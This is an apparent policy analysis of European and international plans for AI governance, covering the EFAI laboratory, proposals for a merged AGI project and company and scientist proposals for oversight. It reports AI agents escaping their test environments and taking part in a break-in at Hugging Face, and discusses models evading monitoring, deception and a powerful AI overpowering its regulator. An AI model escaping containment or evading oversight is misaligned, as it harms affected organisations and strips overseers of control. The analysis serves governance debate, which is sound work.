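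The states are preparing a public consortium, in the form of a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), to hold their shared computing capacity. Other states will be able to join. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company, which will be the laboratory. The company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, according to Libnanews, a French-language news site.

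Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, out of first-phase resources that the French presidency values at more than €1 billion. The founding partners include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The partners will contribute a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. Libnanews reports that the communiqué does not give each company's share or how much the laboratory will receive in cash.

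Public ownership should stop AMD and Schwarz Digits from taking over the laboratory. Neither is a frontier developer, so they have less reason than OpenAI or Google DeepMind to want it to fail. But they could still steer it towards work that helps their own business, especially if much of the pledge arrives as equipment and engineers. AMD would benefit if European researchers wrote their software for its chips instead of Nvidia's, and Schwarz Digits sells cloud services.

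#### What it will study

EFAI's planned research goes well beyond chatbots to include models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools to speed up science, according to Libnanews. A model of the physical world might predict how a scene will change after a robot pushes an object. Earlier plans for the Frontier AI initiative also mentioned AI agents and reinforcement learning, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

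Dariusz Standerski, the Polish deputy minister for digital affairs, wants the next global AI breakthroughs to be made in Europe as well as used there. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish news report, describes the laboratory's task as developing technology beyond today's large language models. That goal is reasonable for a latecomer, since copying the leaders' methods with less money would probably leave Europe permanently behind.

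However, it does little to reduce Europe's present dependence. A hospital that lost access to an American language model could not replace it with a model that predicts how objects move. Unless the new methods eventually overtake language models, or the laboratory changes its programme, EFAI will not provide the substitute that the bargaining argument requires.

#### Safety and release rules

Libnanews's detailed account of the launch communiqué mentions no safety tests, safety framework or procedure for deciding whether to release a model. The research areas it lists do not include interpretability, which CFG wanted at the centre of the mission. The laboratory's director will set the first research programmes and so could still add all of these.

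The founders have promised open science and also expect to create companies from commercially useful results. According to Libnanews, the communiqué does not settle how these aims fit together or set licences for publishing results, models or their parameters. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether EFAI will publish its model weights. This is a safety decision as well as a commercial one, because publication would be irreversible.

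An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first scientific priorities and the rules for allocating public computing time. Libnanews does not list release decisions among the committee's tasks. Its members include the computer scientists Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network, the physicist Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS. They are well qualified to judge research proposals.

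European law may not fill the gap entirely, because a non-profit laboratory might have a better claim to the AI Act's research exemption than a company that intends to sell its models. The governments could avoid the problem by writing a safety framework into the laboratory's founding documents. They still have time because they have not yet established the consortium and the laboratory, chosen a director or reserved the computing time. They plan to announce further contributors when operations start in the second quarter of 2027.

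Private European projects are also under way. At the Paris summit, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to develop computing capacity for advanced AI models. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 80 companies also presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, roughly three times EFAI's announced resources. Some of these companies will presumably want to hire the same researchers as EFAI.

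### EUROPA

The EU has also paid for a model without creating a laboratory. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the private Milan company Domyn, as the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Pala (2026) reports in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* that the consortium will build an openly available model covering all 24 official EU languages.

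The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. In return, AI Central reports, the consortium had to commit to complying with the AI Act, following open-science principles and giving the public broad access to its models. Having a company lead the work on public machines is much quicker than setting up a new institution, but, as AI Central points out, it leaves Europe without a fallback if the single winner fails.

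The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, or weights. Meta released an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters in 2024, though the Commission associates this size with the world's most advanced systems. EUROPA will use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, so it will be cheaper to train than an ordinary model of the same size. EUROPA may well become the best open model for Maltese or Estonian without coming close to the frontier in general ability.

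The consortium's approach to release is more worrying, because it promised public access before it had trained the model, and so before anyone could test what the model could do. The risk is probably small if the model is well behind the frontier. But if it does "match the best", as Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen hopes, it would be better to make publication depend on the results of dangerous-capability tests.

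### How far the computing power would go

EFAI's seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running without a break:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

This is slightly less than the 13,800 GPUs that AI Central reports Mistral has in a single new data centre near Paris. The gigafactories are meant to be larger. Antena 3 reports that the EU wants to support four with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000 each.

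CFG asked for 200,000 superchips. If these are the Nvidia GB200s that it uses for its other estimates, each contains two GPUs, for a total of 400,000 GPUs. CFG noted in early 2025 that private developers such as OpenAI were already building clusters with more than 100,000 of these superchips. The companies have kept building since, so the largest clusters of 2026 are probably further ahead of EFAI than the table suggests.

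| Computing resource | GPUs | EFAI's 11,400 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 | 83% |
| Smaller EU gigafactory (planned) | 25,000–75,000 | 15–46% |
| Larger EU gigafactory (planned) | 40,000–100,000 | 11–29% |
| OpenAI-type cluster, early 2025 (under construction) | more than 200,000 | less than 6% |
| CFG's proposal | 400,000 | about 3% |

The comparison is rough because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, and the governments have not said which machines they will offer. Libnanews adds that the value of the hours will depend on whether the laboratory can group enough processors for its most demanding experiments. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. If ten sites each supplied a tenth of the hours, the laboratory would have only about 1,100 chips in any one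 place.

Cost explains much of the gap. CFG estimates that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 GB200s, or €80,000 each. At that price, 200,000 would cost €16 billion, around half of CFG's three-year budget. EFAI's private pledge of €800 million would buy 10,000 if all of it arrived in cash and the laboratory spent none of it on salaries or electricity.

Still, 100 million GPU-hours is enough for serious research. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, and Meta reported about 31 million for its 405-billion-parameter model. On similar chips, EFAI could repeat DeepSeek's run 35 times a year or Meta's three times. CFG takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that the developer with the most money will not always win. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which can use far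 more computing power than the final run.

A laboratory that wanted to compete at the frontier would face rapidly rising costs. According to CFG, the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. CFG also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one from 2027. But EFAI's computing allowance would stay the same for five years. At CFG's rate, costs in the fifth year would be about 150 times (3.5⁴) those in the first, so an allowance that covered a tenth of the cost of a frontier model at the start would cover less than a thousandth by the end. In practice this share should fall more slowly, because governments will replace old machines with better ones and the companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending so quickly.

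The gigafactories could narrow the gap, and CFG expected the Frontier AI Initiative to use them. The Commission plans to choose the winning bids by early 2027, and the builders will then have 18 months, so the first centres should open around mid-2028. Public money is to cover at most 35% of the investment. Private investors will want a return on the rest, and a non-profit laboratory would have to pay for its computing time or persuade governments to reserve some for it.

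## The case for one joint project in place of separate company efforts

A public laboratory with a small share of the industry's chips cannot set the pace of AI development. Some people conclude that governments should merge the companies' frontier work into a single project instead of adding another competitor. That project would start with the best models, chips and researchers, and might get far enough ahead to slow down when safety required it.

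### Time and scarce experts

Suppose a developer finds a serious fault in its newest model and needs nine months to fix it. If its nearest rival is three months behind and keeps working, the rival will be six months ahead by the time the fault is fixed. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the developer can spend nine months on the fix and still lead by 15 months. A company in a close race can accept a pause of 11 days, like OpenAI's in September 2026, but probably not one of nine months.

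Brundage adds that a large lead protects against careless outsiders, because a small project could not catch up even if it ignored safety. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, says that a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

A project can get this lead by moving faster or by holding others back. Brundage expects pooling to speed up development because no company has most of the relevant computing power. Companies also often surprise each other with new results, so each probably knows things the others do not. Forethought's plan would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop.

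That is a gamble, because it helps only if the project does stop. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that if governments merge the companies partly to beat China, they may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time.

Brundage's other practical argument is that a merged project could put skilled people to work where the danger is greatest. The best security engineer in the industry, for example, works for one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. This argument seems more persuasive for security than for safety research, because researchers can publish a safety method for everyone to use, but each company has to guard its own model weights.

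### Three ways to treat the companies

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes outlawing advanced AI development everywhere except in one joint institution. Brundage would start with a few willing companies and countries and merge their work in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies. This partnership would get the best chips first.

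| | MAGIC | Brundage's plan | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | MAGIC recruits and vets its own, and bars them from similar work afterwards | Company experts test each other's models, then work on shared ones | Staff work under government-level security |
| Computing power | Companies may not train models above a set limit | Companies contribute a growing share of their own | The partnership buys the newest chips and later passes them on |
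| Intellectual property | MAGIC vets its results before sharing them with member countries | Brundage leaves this open | Companies agree terms before joining and can profit |
| Right to release | MAGIC decides | Members decide, with wider approval for the biggest decisions | The US government decides after consulting allies and companies |

#### MAGIC

MAGIC is the strictest version of exclusivity. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single calculations) for any training run outside MAGIC. Member countries would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that refused to join. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

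MAGIC's suggested limit on outside training, 10²⁴ operations, was very low. Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times as much. Forethought's 2026 plan also restricts outside training, but from 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Any fixed limit will go out of date, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time, so a company could lose the right to do work that was legal the year before.

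Inside MAGIC, researchers would first try to match existing models with systems they could understand and prove safe. They would build more capable ones only after that, and they would stop if the proof failed. They would work in separate groups, on computers isolated from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, proposes that it hire from around the world. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that security may make this difficult, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while few took part in the most advanced research.

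An article in TIME said the aim was to "take AGI development out of the hands of private firms". Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments could pass a ban on private AGI development, which is a large omission.

#### Brundage's plan

Brundage's plan has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. Companies and governments develop secure chips and data centres. Companies might share a site's power supply and guards but keep their own chips, and the US National Security Agency could regularly test the defences.
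2. Companies test each other's models, pool safety research and agree on a common safety framework. Governments and the public help to decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. The members combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI far beyond human ability, with safety tests along the way.
4. They distribute the benefits. People everywhere get limited access to the strongest system and freer access to weaker versions, some of which the members might publish as open-weight models.

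Security comes first because thieves could otherwise take everything the companies had pooled. Brundage also suggests dividing up the technical secrets so that no single employee could leak them all, though he worries that dividing them too much would make it hard for outsiders to trust the project. The companies would probably need special permission under competition law.

During the first two steps, companies would presumably keep their own products and make their own release decisions. In the third step, they would share a model and so have to make those decisions together. Brundage does not settle who could sell the resulting technology. Companies will want to know that before they share their secrets, so the plan could easily stall after the second step. Even if it did, the companies would still have better security and a habit of testing each other's models, whereas a failed attempt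 to set up MAGIC might achieve nothing.

#### Belfield's partnership

Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter aircraft. One American company leads the work, other companies have subcontracts, and allied governments get more access if they pay more. (Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and excess costs.)

The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, it would do this again with each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years. Companies could still train their own models, but chip makers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. It would later sell or transfer its used chips to licensed companies and agencies.

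This would restrict a company that wanted to stay at the frontier almost as much as a ban. A company that joined could help build the shared model, and licensed companies might adapt it for particular uses and sell access. Belfield expects firms to cooperate more willingly on these terms than under nationalisation, which would cost trillions of dollars if governments paid the market price.

Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and avoiding misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, but they suggest that feasibility is a real weakness, since even someone exploring the idea ranks the allied project last on it.

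Security requirements could also undermine the argument about scarce experts. Belfield notes that staff at many secret government facilities work in cramped, windowless rooms, need permission to travel to foreign conferences and have to disclose their finances and private lives. Some employers accept only citizens. Many of the experts a merged project most wanted to hire might refuse these conditions or fail to qualify.

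### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, was a shared monopoly that worked but eventually ended. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) calls it a useful precedent because satellite communications, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value.

In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T told regulators it planned a global satellite system. US officials did not want a private monopoly, especially one that would mostly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some government influence. Telecommunications companies and the general public each got half the shares, and the president appointed three of the 15 directors.

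COMSAT managed Intelsat and hired other companies to develop the satellites. Member countries invested and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions. Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use, so the United States began with about 60%, but the most important decisions also needed some allied votes. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

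COMSAT did not keep the role that a frontier developer might want. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), gave COMSAT a management contract that ended six years after the treaty took effect in 1973. The American share of the vote could no longer exceed 40%.

#### The duty not to harm the shared system

The United States wanted members to use only Intelsat for international public communications. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) reports that France and others wanted to allow regional systems, partly because they thought too many contracts were going to American companies. The compromise, Article XIV(d), required any member planning a separate international system to consult Intelsat first and "avoid significant economic harm" to the shared one. Intelsat could reply only with recommendations.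 The treaty did not apply to separate systems used solely for national security.

This restrained members very little. Schwartz counted six separate international systems that Intelsat had reviewed, including European, Arab and South-East Asian networks. Each time, Intelsat found that the new system would cause no significant harm.

The United States then reversed its policy. Five companies applied to offer private international satellite services, and in November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required such systems. American regulators conditionally authorised them in July 1985. At first, the new systems could not connect to the public telephone network, whose traffic was Intelsat's main business.

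Rein and Frank, in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, trace the American commitment through the 1962 law, the 1964 agreement and the 1971 treaty. But Schwartz points out that the 1962 law also allowed additional satellite systems if the national interest required them. A joint AI project would be in a similar position if its strongest member could decide alone that exclusivity no longer served its interests.

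Intelsat's early monopoly probably depended more on US control of rocket launches than on the treaty. The United States was the only member that could launch communications satellites, and in 1965 it banned launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from its territory. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. AI chips could give Belfield's partnership similar control, but only until outsiders learned to make good enough chips themselves.

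#### Privatisation

Intelsat charged all its users the same price for the same type of service. When competitors and undersea fibre-optic cables forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it also had to cut them for poorer countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich countries lost interest, and the Cold War reasons for American support disappeared. The members fully privatised Intelsat in 2001.

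A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to make sure that Intelsat, now a private company, met its public obligations. ITSO's director general complains in *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) that Intelsat refused to use the agreed funding formula and paid much less than it owed. This is only ITSO's side of the dispute, but it shows the danger of a public overseer depending on money from the company it oversees. An AI project that later transferred its work to private owners would need to fund its overseers separately.

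Intelsat's customers suffered little harm when its monopoly ended, because they gained more choice and often lower prices. But a joint AI project that lost its exclusivity would also lose much of the lead that was supposed to make it safer.

#### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's 2026 plan adapts this approach to AI. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models, but the project would own the intellectual property. Companies could buy shares and receive profits, but they would have no votes.

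The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founding countries would share 15%. A simple majority of votes would decide most matters. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a release but not approve one alone. The company that built the model would have no vote.

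This gives a clearer answer on release decisions than any of the three earlier designs, but it is harder to arrange than Intelsat was. Forethought notes that AGI would have much greater military value than communications satellites, that private companies now lead the technology, and that the United States depends on allies for essential parts of the chip supply.

### Who would control the project

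A project powerful enough to slow down without fear of competitors might also be powerful enough to ignore the governments that created it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario of very rapid progress in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world, and nobody could force it to share that power, though it could choose to.

Forethought's 2024 research note concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, largely because of this danger, although it calls the question very uncertain. Rival developers have the expertise to spot each other's wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up. In a single project, a small group could more easily keep the best systems for itself or secretly train them to be loyal to its leaders.

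Brundage replies that governments can put the technology in one place without giving one group power over it. Examples include CERN and electricity monopolies that must serve everyone. In an AI project, governments and the public would help set the rules for how models behave. The most important decisions would need broad approval, as amendments to the US Constitution do, and Brundage suggests that randomly selected people could make some of them. Belfield adds that only a few technology giants can afford frontier training, so the change would be "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

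Neither reply is fully convincing. Unlike an electricity company, a project with extremely capable AI might be able to use its product to overpower its regulator. Going from four projects to one is also a bigger change than it appears, because it leaves no competitor to check the remaining project's claims.

Physical controls might work better than voting rules. Forethought's 2026 plan would spread the data centres across the founding countries and give each founder's leaders a switch to shut them down. It would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders cooperated. Forethought is not sure this is technically feasible. With these protections, it tentatively favours an international project, partly because it expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to slide into dictatorship than any one country.

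### A single point of failure

Whether one project is safer than four depends on the type of failure. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 19%:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

A single project would be safer if its risk was below 19%. But suppose the catastrophe happens only if every developer overlooks the same flaw, and each has a 5% chance of overlooking it. Four independent developers would all miss it about six times in a million (0.05⁴), while a single project would miss it one time in 20. Real companies use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so having four would help much less than this, but it would still help.

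Merging would therefore help most against a catastrophe that one careless developer could cause alone, and least against mistakes that a competitor would have noticed. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Belfield worries that one standard approach to training could have unintended consequences.

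A single project could also fail because of theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from governments, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought's 2024 note finds the overall effect on security unclear.

Brundage accepts that the project could turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would keep its tasks narrow, leave companies the work they do better, and decide in advance how to close the project if it failed. Closing it might be difficult if the companies had given up their own frontier teams.

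### Projects outside the agreement

Even a merged project would not include everyone. Brundage expects the project's members to watch outsiders through their intelligence services and to stay ahead with more chips and better engineers. The project would learn from research published around the world while releasing only some of its own. If safety work took longer than expected, the project could slow down, but only as long as its lead over outsiders allowed.

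Whether to include China is the hardest membership question. Brundage thinks China might join if the security work in the first step succeeded and the project was open about what it was doing. Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of espionage, and reassure it with inspections and shared test results. According to Forethought's 2024 note, a merger in the West could lead China to combine its own projects and try harder to steal model weights, which would shrink the West's lead.

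A lead also protects against some dangers better than others. Having the stronger system helps if the threat is that a rival's AI will overpower everyone else's. But if any model above a certain level can help someone make a biological weapon, an outsider only has to reach that level, and the lead only gives the project time to prepare defences. Brundage admits that he cannot rule this out, and would use the project's own AI and physical protection against disease to make society more resilient.

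He is also unsure what to do about military AI. Intelsat avoided a similar problem with satellites by exempting national-security systems, and armed forces set up their own. If an AI agreement had the same exemption, any member government could run a frontier project outside it.

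## The case for overseeing the companies instead of building a laboratory

Some of the people most worried about AI think a joint laboratory would be a distraction. They argue that governments mainly lack a way to make developers obey rules, which another laboratory would not provide. They want governments to work instead on binding limits on AI and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

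### Why another research site might not help

They argue against three kinds of laboratory. A new public laboratory is politically feasible, and Europe is setting one up, but it would probably stay two or three generations behind the leading companies and have little effect on what those companies train or release. A single project that absorbed the companies while everyone else paused could make AI much safer, but the companies' leaders would almost certainly refuse to merge. Even Mistral, which is well behind the frontier, would probably resist. A centre that only studied safety would be easier to create, but no developer would have to act on its findings.

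Governments should therefore first agree on red lines, limits that no developer may cross, and set up the inspectorate afterwards. One red line might forbid the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Rules to protect the ozone layer developed in roughly this order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few firm duties, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited particular chemicals, and later amendments tightened the limits. The EU likewise passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold. Negotiators could also build on the promise leading developers made in Seoul in 2024 to define which risks they would consider intolerable.

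The argument's premises are that AI could cause a catastrophe within months or a few years and that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research.

If a catastrophe is much further off, governments have time to build both a laboratory and an inspectorate. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957, three years after its founding treaty took effect. A laboratory that needed five years to produce useful work would be too late for a danger two years away but a reasonable response to one 20 years away.

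If the main shortage is research, inspectors might have nothing reliable to check. A ban on deceptive models, for example, would be hard to enforce without a dependable test for deception. There is some evidence that research is the shortage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, a problem that political will alone cannot fix.

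The argument also seems to rest on too much optimism about treaties. Part of the argument is that merging the companies is unrealistic, but binding red lines would need American support, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could slow innovation, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. Congress may become more willing to act when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but a formal treaty would still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

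### What inspectors have managed elsewhere

An IAEA for AI would need access to part of the chip supply chain to locate and inspect the largest data centres. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force a country to comply or to keep admitting inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with it in July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

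Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, looked at cases from Iran, Syria and Russia involving the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the OPCW. It concluded that plans for an AI inspectorate must take account of the difficulties both have faced. Syria, for example, joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017, which the organization had been unable to prevent.

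Inspectors could probably find the largest AI data centres from their electricity use. Judging what goes on inside would be harder, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is the way nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is.

People who want inspectors may also support a laboratory. Lawfare reports that Hassabis has supported a CERN for AI, but the detailed plan he published in July 2026 is for a standards body, which would test models but not build them.

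### Hassabis's standards body

The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and want the United States to set the terms, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the testing to be compulsory and done by the government or by outsiders it has approved, according to a Japanese news report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The three differ over who should have the power to stop a model.

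In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a new body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier-class. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

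The companies would probably provide most of the money. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. In the voluntary phase, the body could do little to a developer that ignored it. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, has noted that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because ignoring them had real consequences, TechCentral reports.

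This design needs a lot of research capacity, but the body would not need to train a frontier model. Hassabis wants it to attract first-rate technical staff and have enough computing power for large-scale testing. It would consult the companies when developing its first tests but eventually write secret tests of its own.

A review just before release would have come too late to catch some recent failures. RTTNews' *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were experimental and had escaped from their test environments. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers in an emergency, but the procedure he describes in detail concerns release.

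The plan is also weak outside the United States. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier-class models from any country, but he does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. TechCentral adds that African governments would have no voice in a body that could decide which models reached them.

### Amodei's power to block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would apply much earlier. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they started training it, when staff began using it, and before release. The authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release, following a clear procedure, if it posed an unacceptable risk or if its safeguards did not match its capabilities. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.

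The American government can already stop a model without such a law. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, and the company had to disable both worldwide. TechCentral reported that service returned two weeks later, after talks that Anthropic said had followed no rules or protocol. A legal procedure would make such decisions more predictable, though the government would keep its export powers unless Congress removed them.

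Amodei's most unusual proposal is a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. This would make little difference while each generation takes many months, but a large difference if AI could build one in days. If each model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

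Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make later models more capable. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because they saw neither the original date nor the work that will decide when training starts. The objection is fair, and also a good argument for the law Amodei wants.

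In this design, the government holds the authority but approved outside organisations could do much of the testing, so the regulator might begin with a fairly small research staff. It would still need people who could dispute a developer's evidence, especially when it decides whether to extend a waiting period. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but worries that companies could easily satisfy the law with reports that reveal little.

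A bill in Congress would grant a narrower version of this power. The Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July with four co-sponsors, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Others consider Amodei's plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei opposes a ban or a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

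### Altman and Brockman's limits on capability

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's, 30 November 2026. They want developers to agree on capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

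OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests, as the basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of text before seeing it, the perplexity over N pieces is:

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one quarter would score 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

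Companies could compare their scores only if they used the same text and divided it into pieces the same way. The text would also have to stay secret. A small neutral body could manage this. Judging whether people can monitor a model is a harder research problem. Later training can also make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

The proposal does not name a body to enforce the limits, so for now the authority would remain with the companies. An earlier version by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not name one either. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), it also did not specify which safety milestone developers would have to reach or who would verify it. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar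 standards. Publishing a threshold would not solve that problem unless someone could check which companies had crossed it.

### The scientists' international body

The scientists' proposal is the only one of the four that starts with an international institution. On 13 October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published an open letter prompted by the escapes of that summer. They wanted organisations to keep hacking-capable models on computers with no connection to outside networks until safer arrangements existed. An international body would set standards for those arrangements. Developers would have to report containment failures to the body, which would eventually publish the reports.

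The letter came a month after six companies signed the White House accord, which has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter's three recommendations would not let the international body block releases either, so national governments would presumably have to enforce its standards. The body would need engineers who could try to break out of a proposed test environment, but they could do much of that work with models already on sale.

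Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. Even if he is right, common engineering standards would be useful. Henna Virkkunen said the EU's AI Act was already sufficient to deal with AI systems that go rogue, but developers elsewhere can train models without selling them in Europe.

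The letter also called for more safety research, and Bengio runs a safety laboratory, LawZero. At least some of the inspectorate's supporters evidently do not think that governments have to choose between overseeing companies and building a laboratory.

| Proposal | Who holds the authority | What they could stop | Research capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body under US government oversight | Release in the United States, once the tests are compulsory | High: its own experts, secret tests and computing power |
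| Amodei | The US government | Training, internal use and release | Moderate: approved outsiders can test, but the regulator must judge the evidence |
| Altman and Brockman | The companies, until someone creates an enforcer | Progress beyond an agreed threshold | Low for perplexity, high for judging whether people can monitor a model |
| The scientists' letter | An international body for standards and reports; governments would have to enforce them | Nothing directly | Moderate: engineers to test containment |

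### The cartel charge

Smaller developers suspect that the largest ones will write the rules for their own benefit. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Two days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's plan, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

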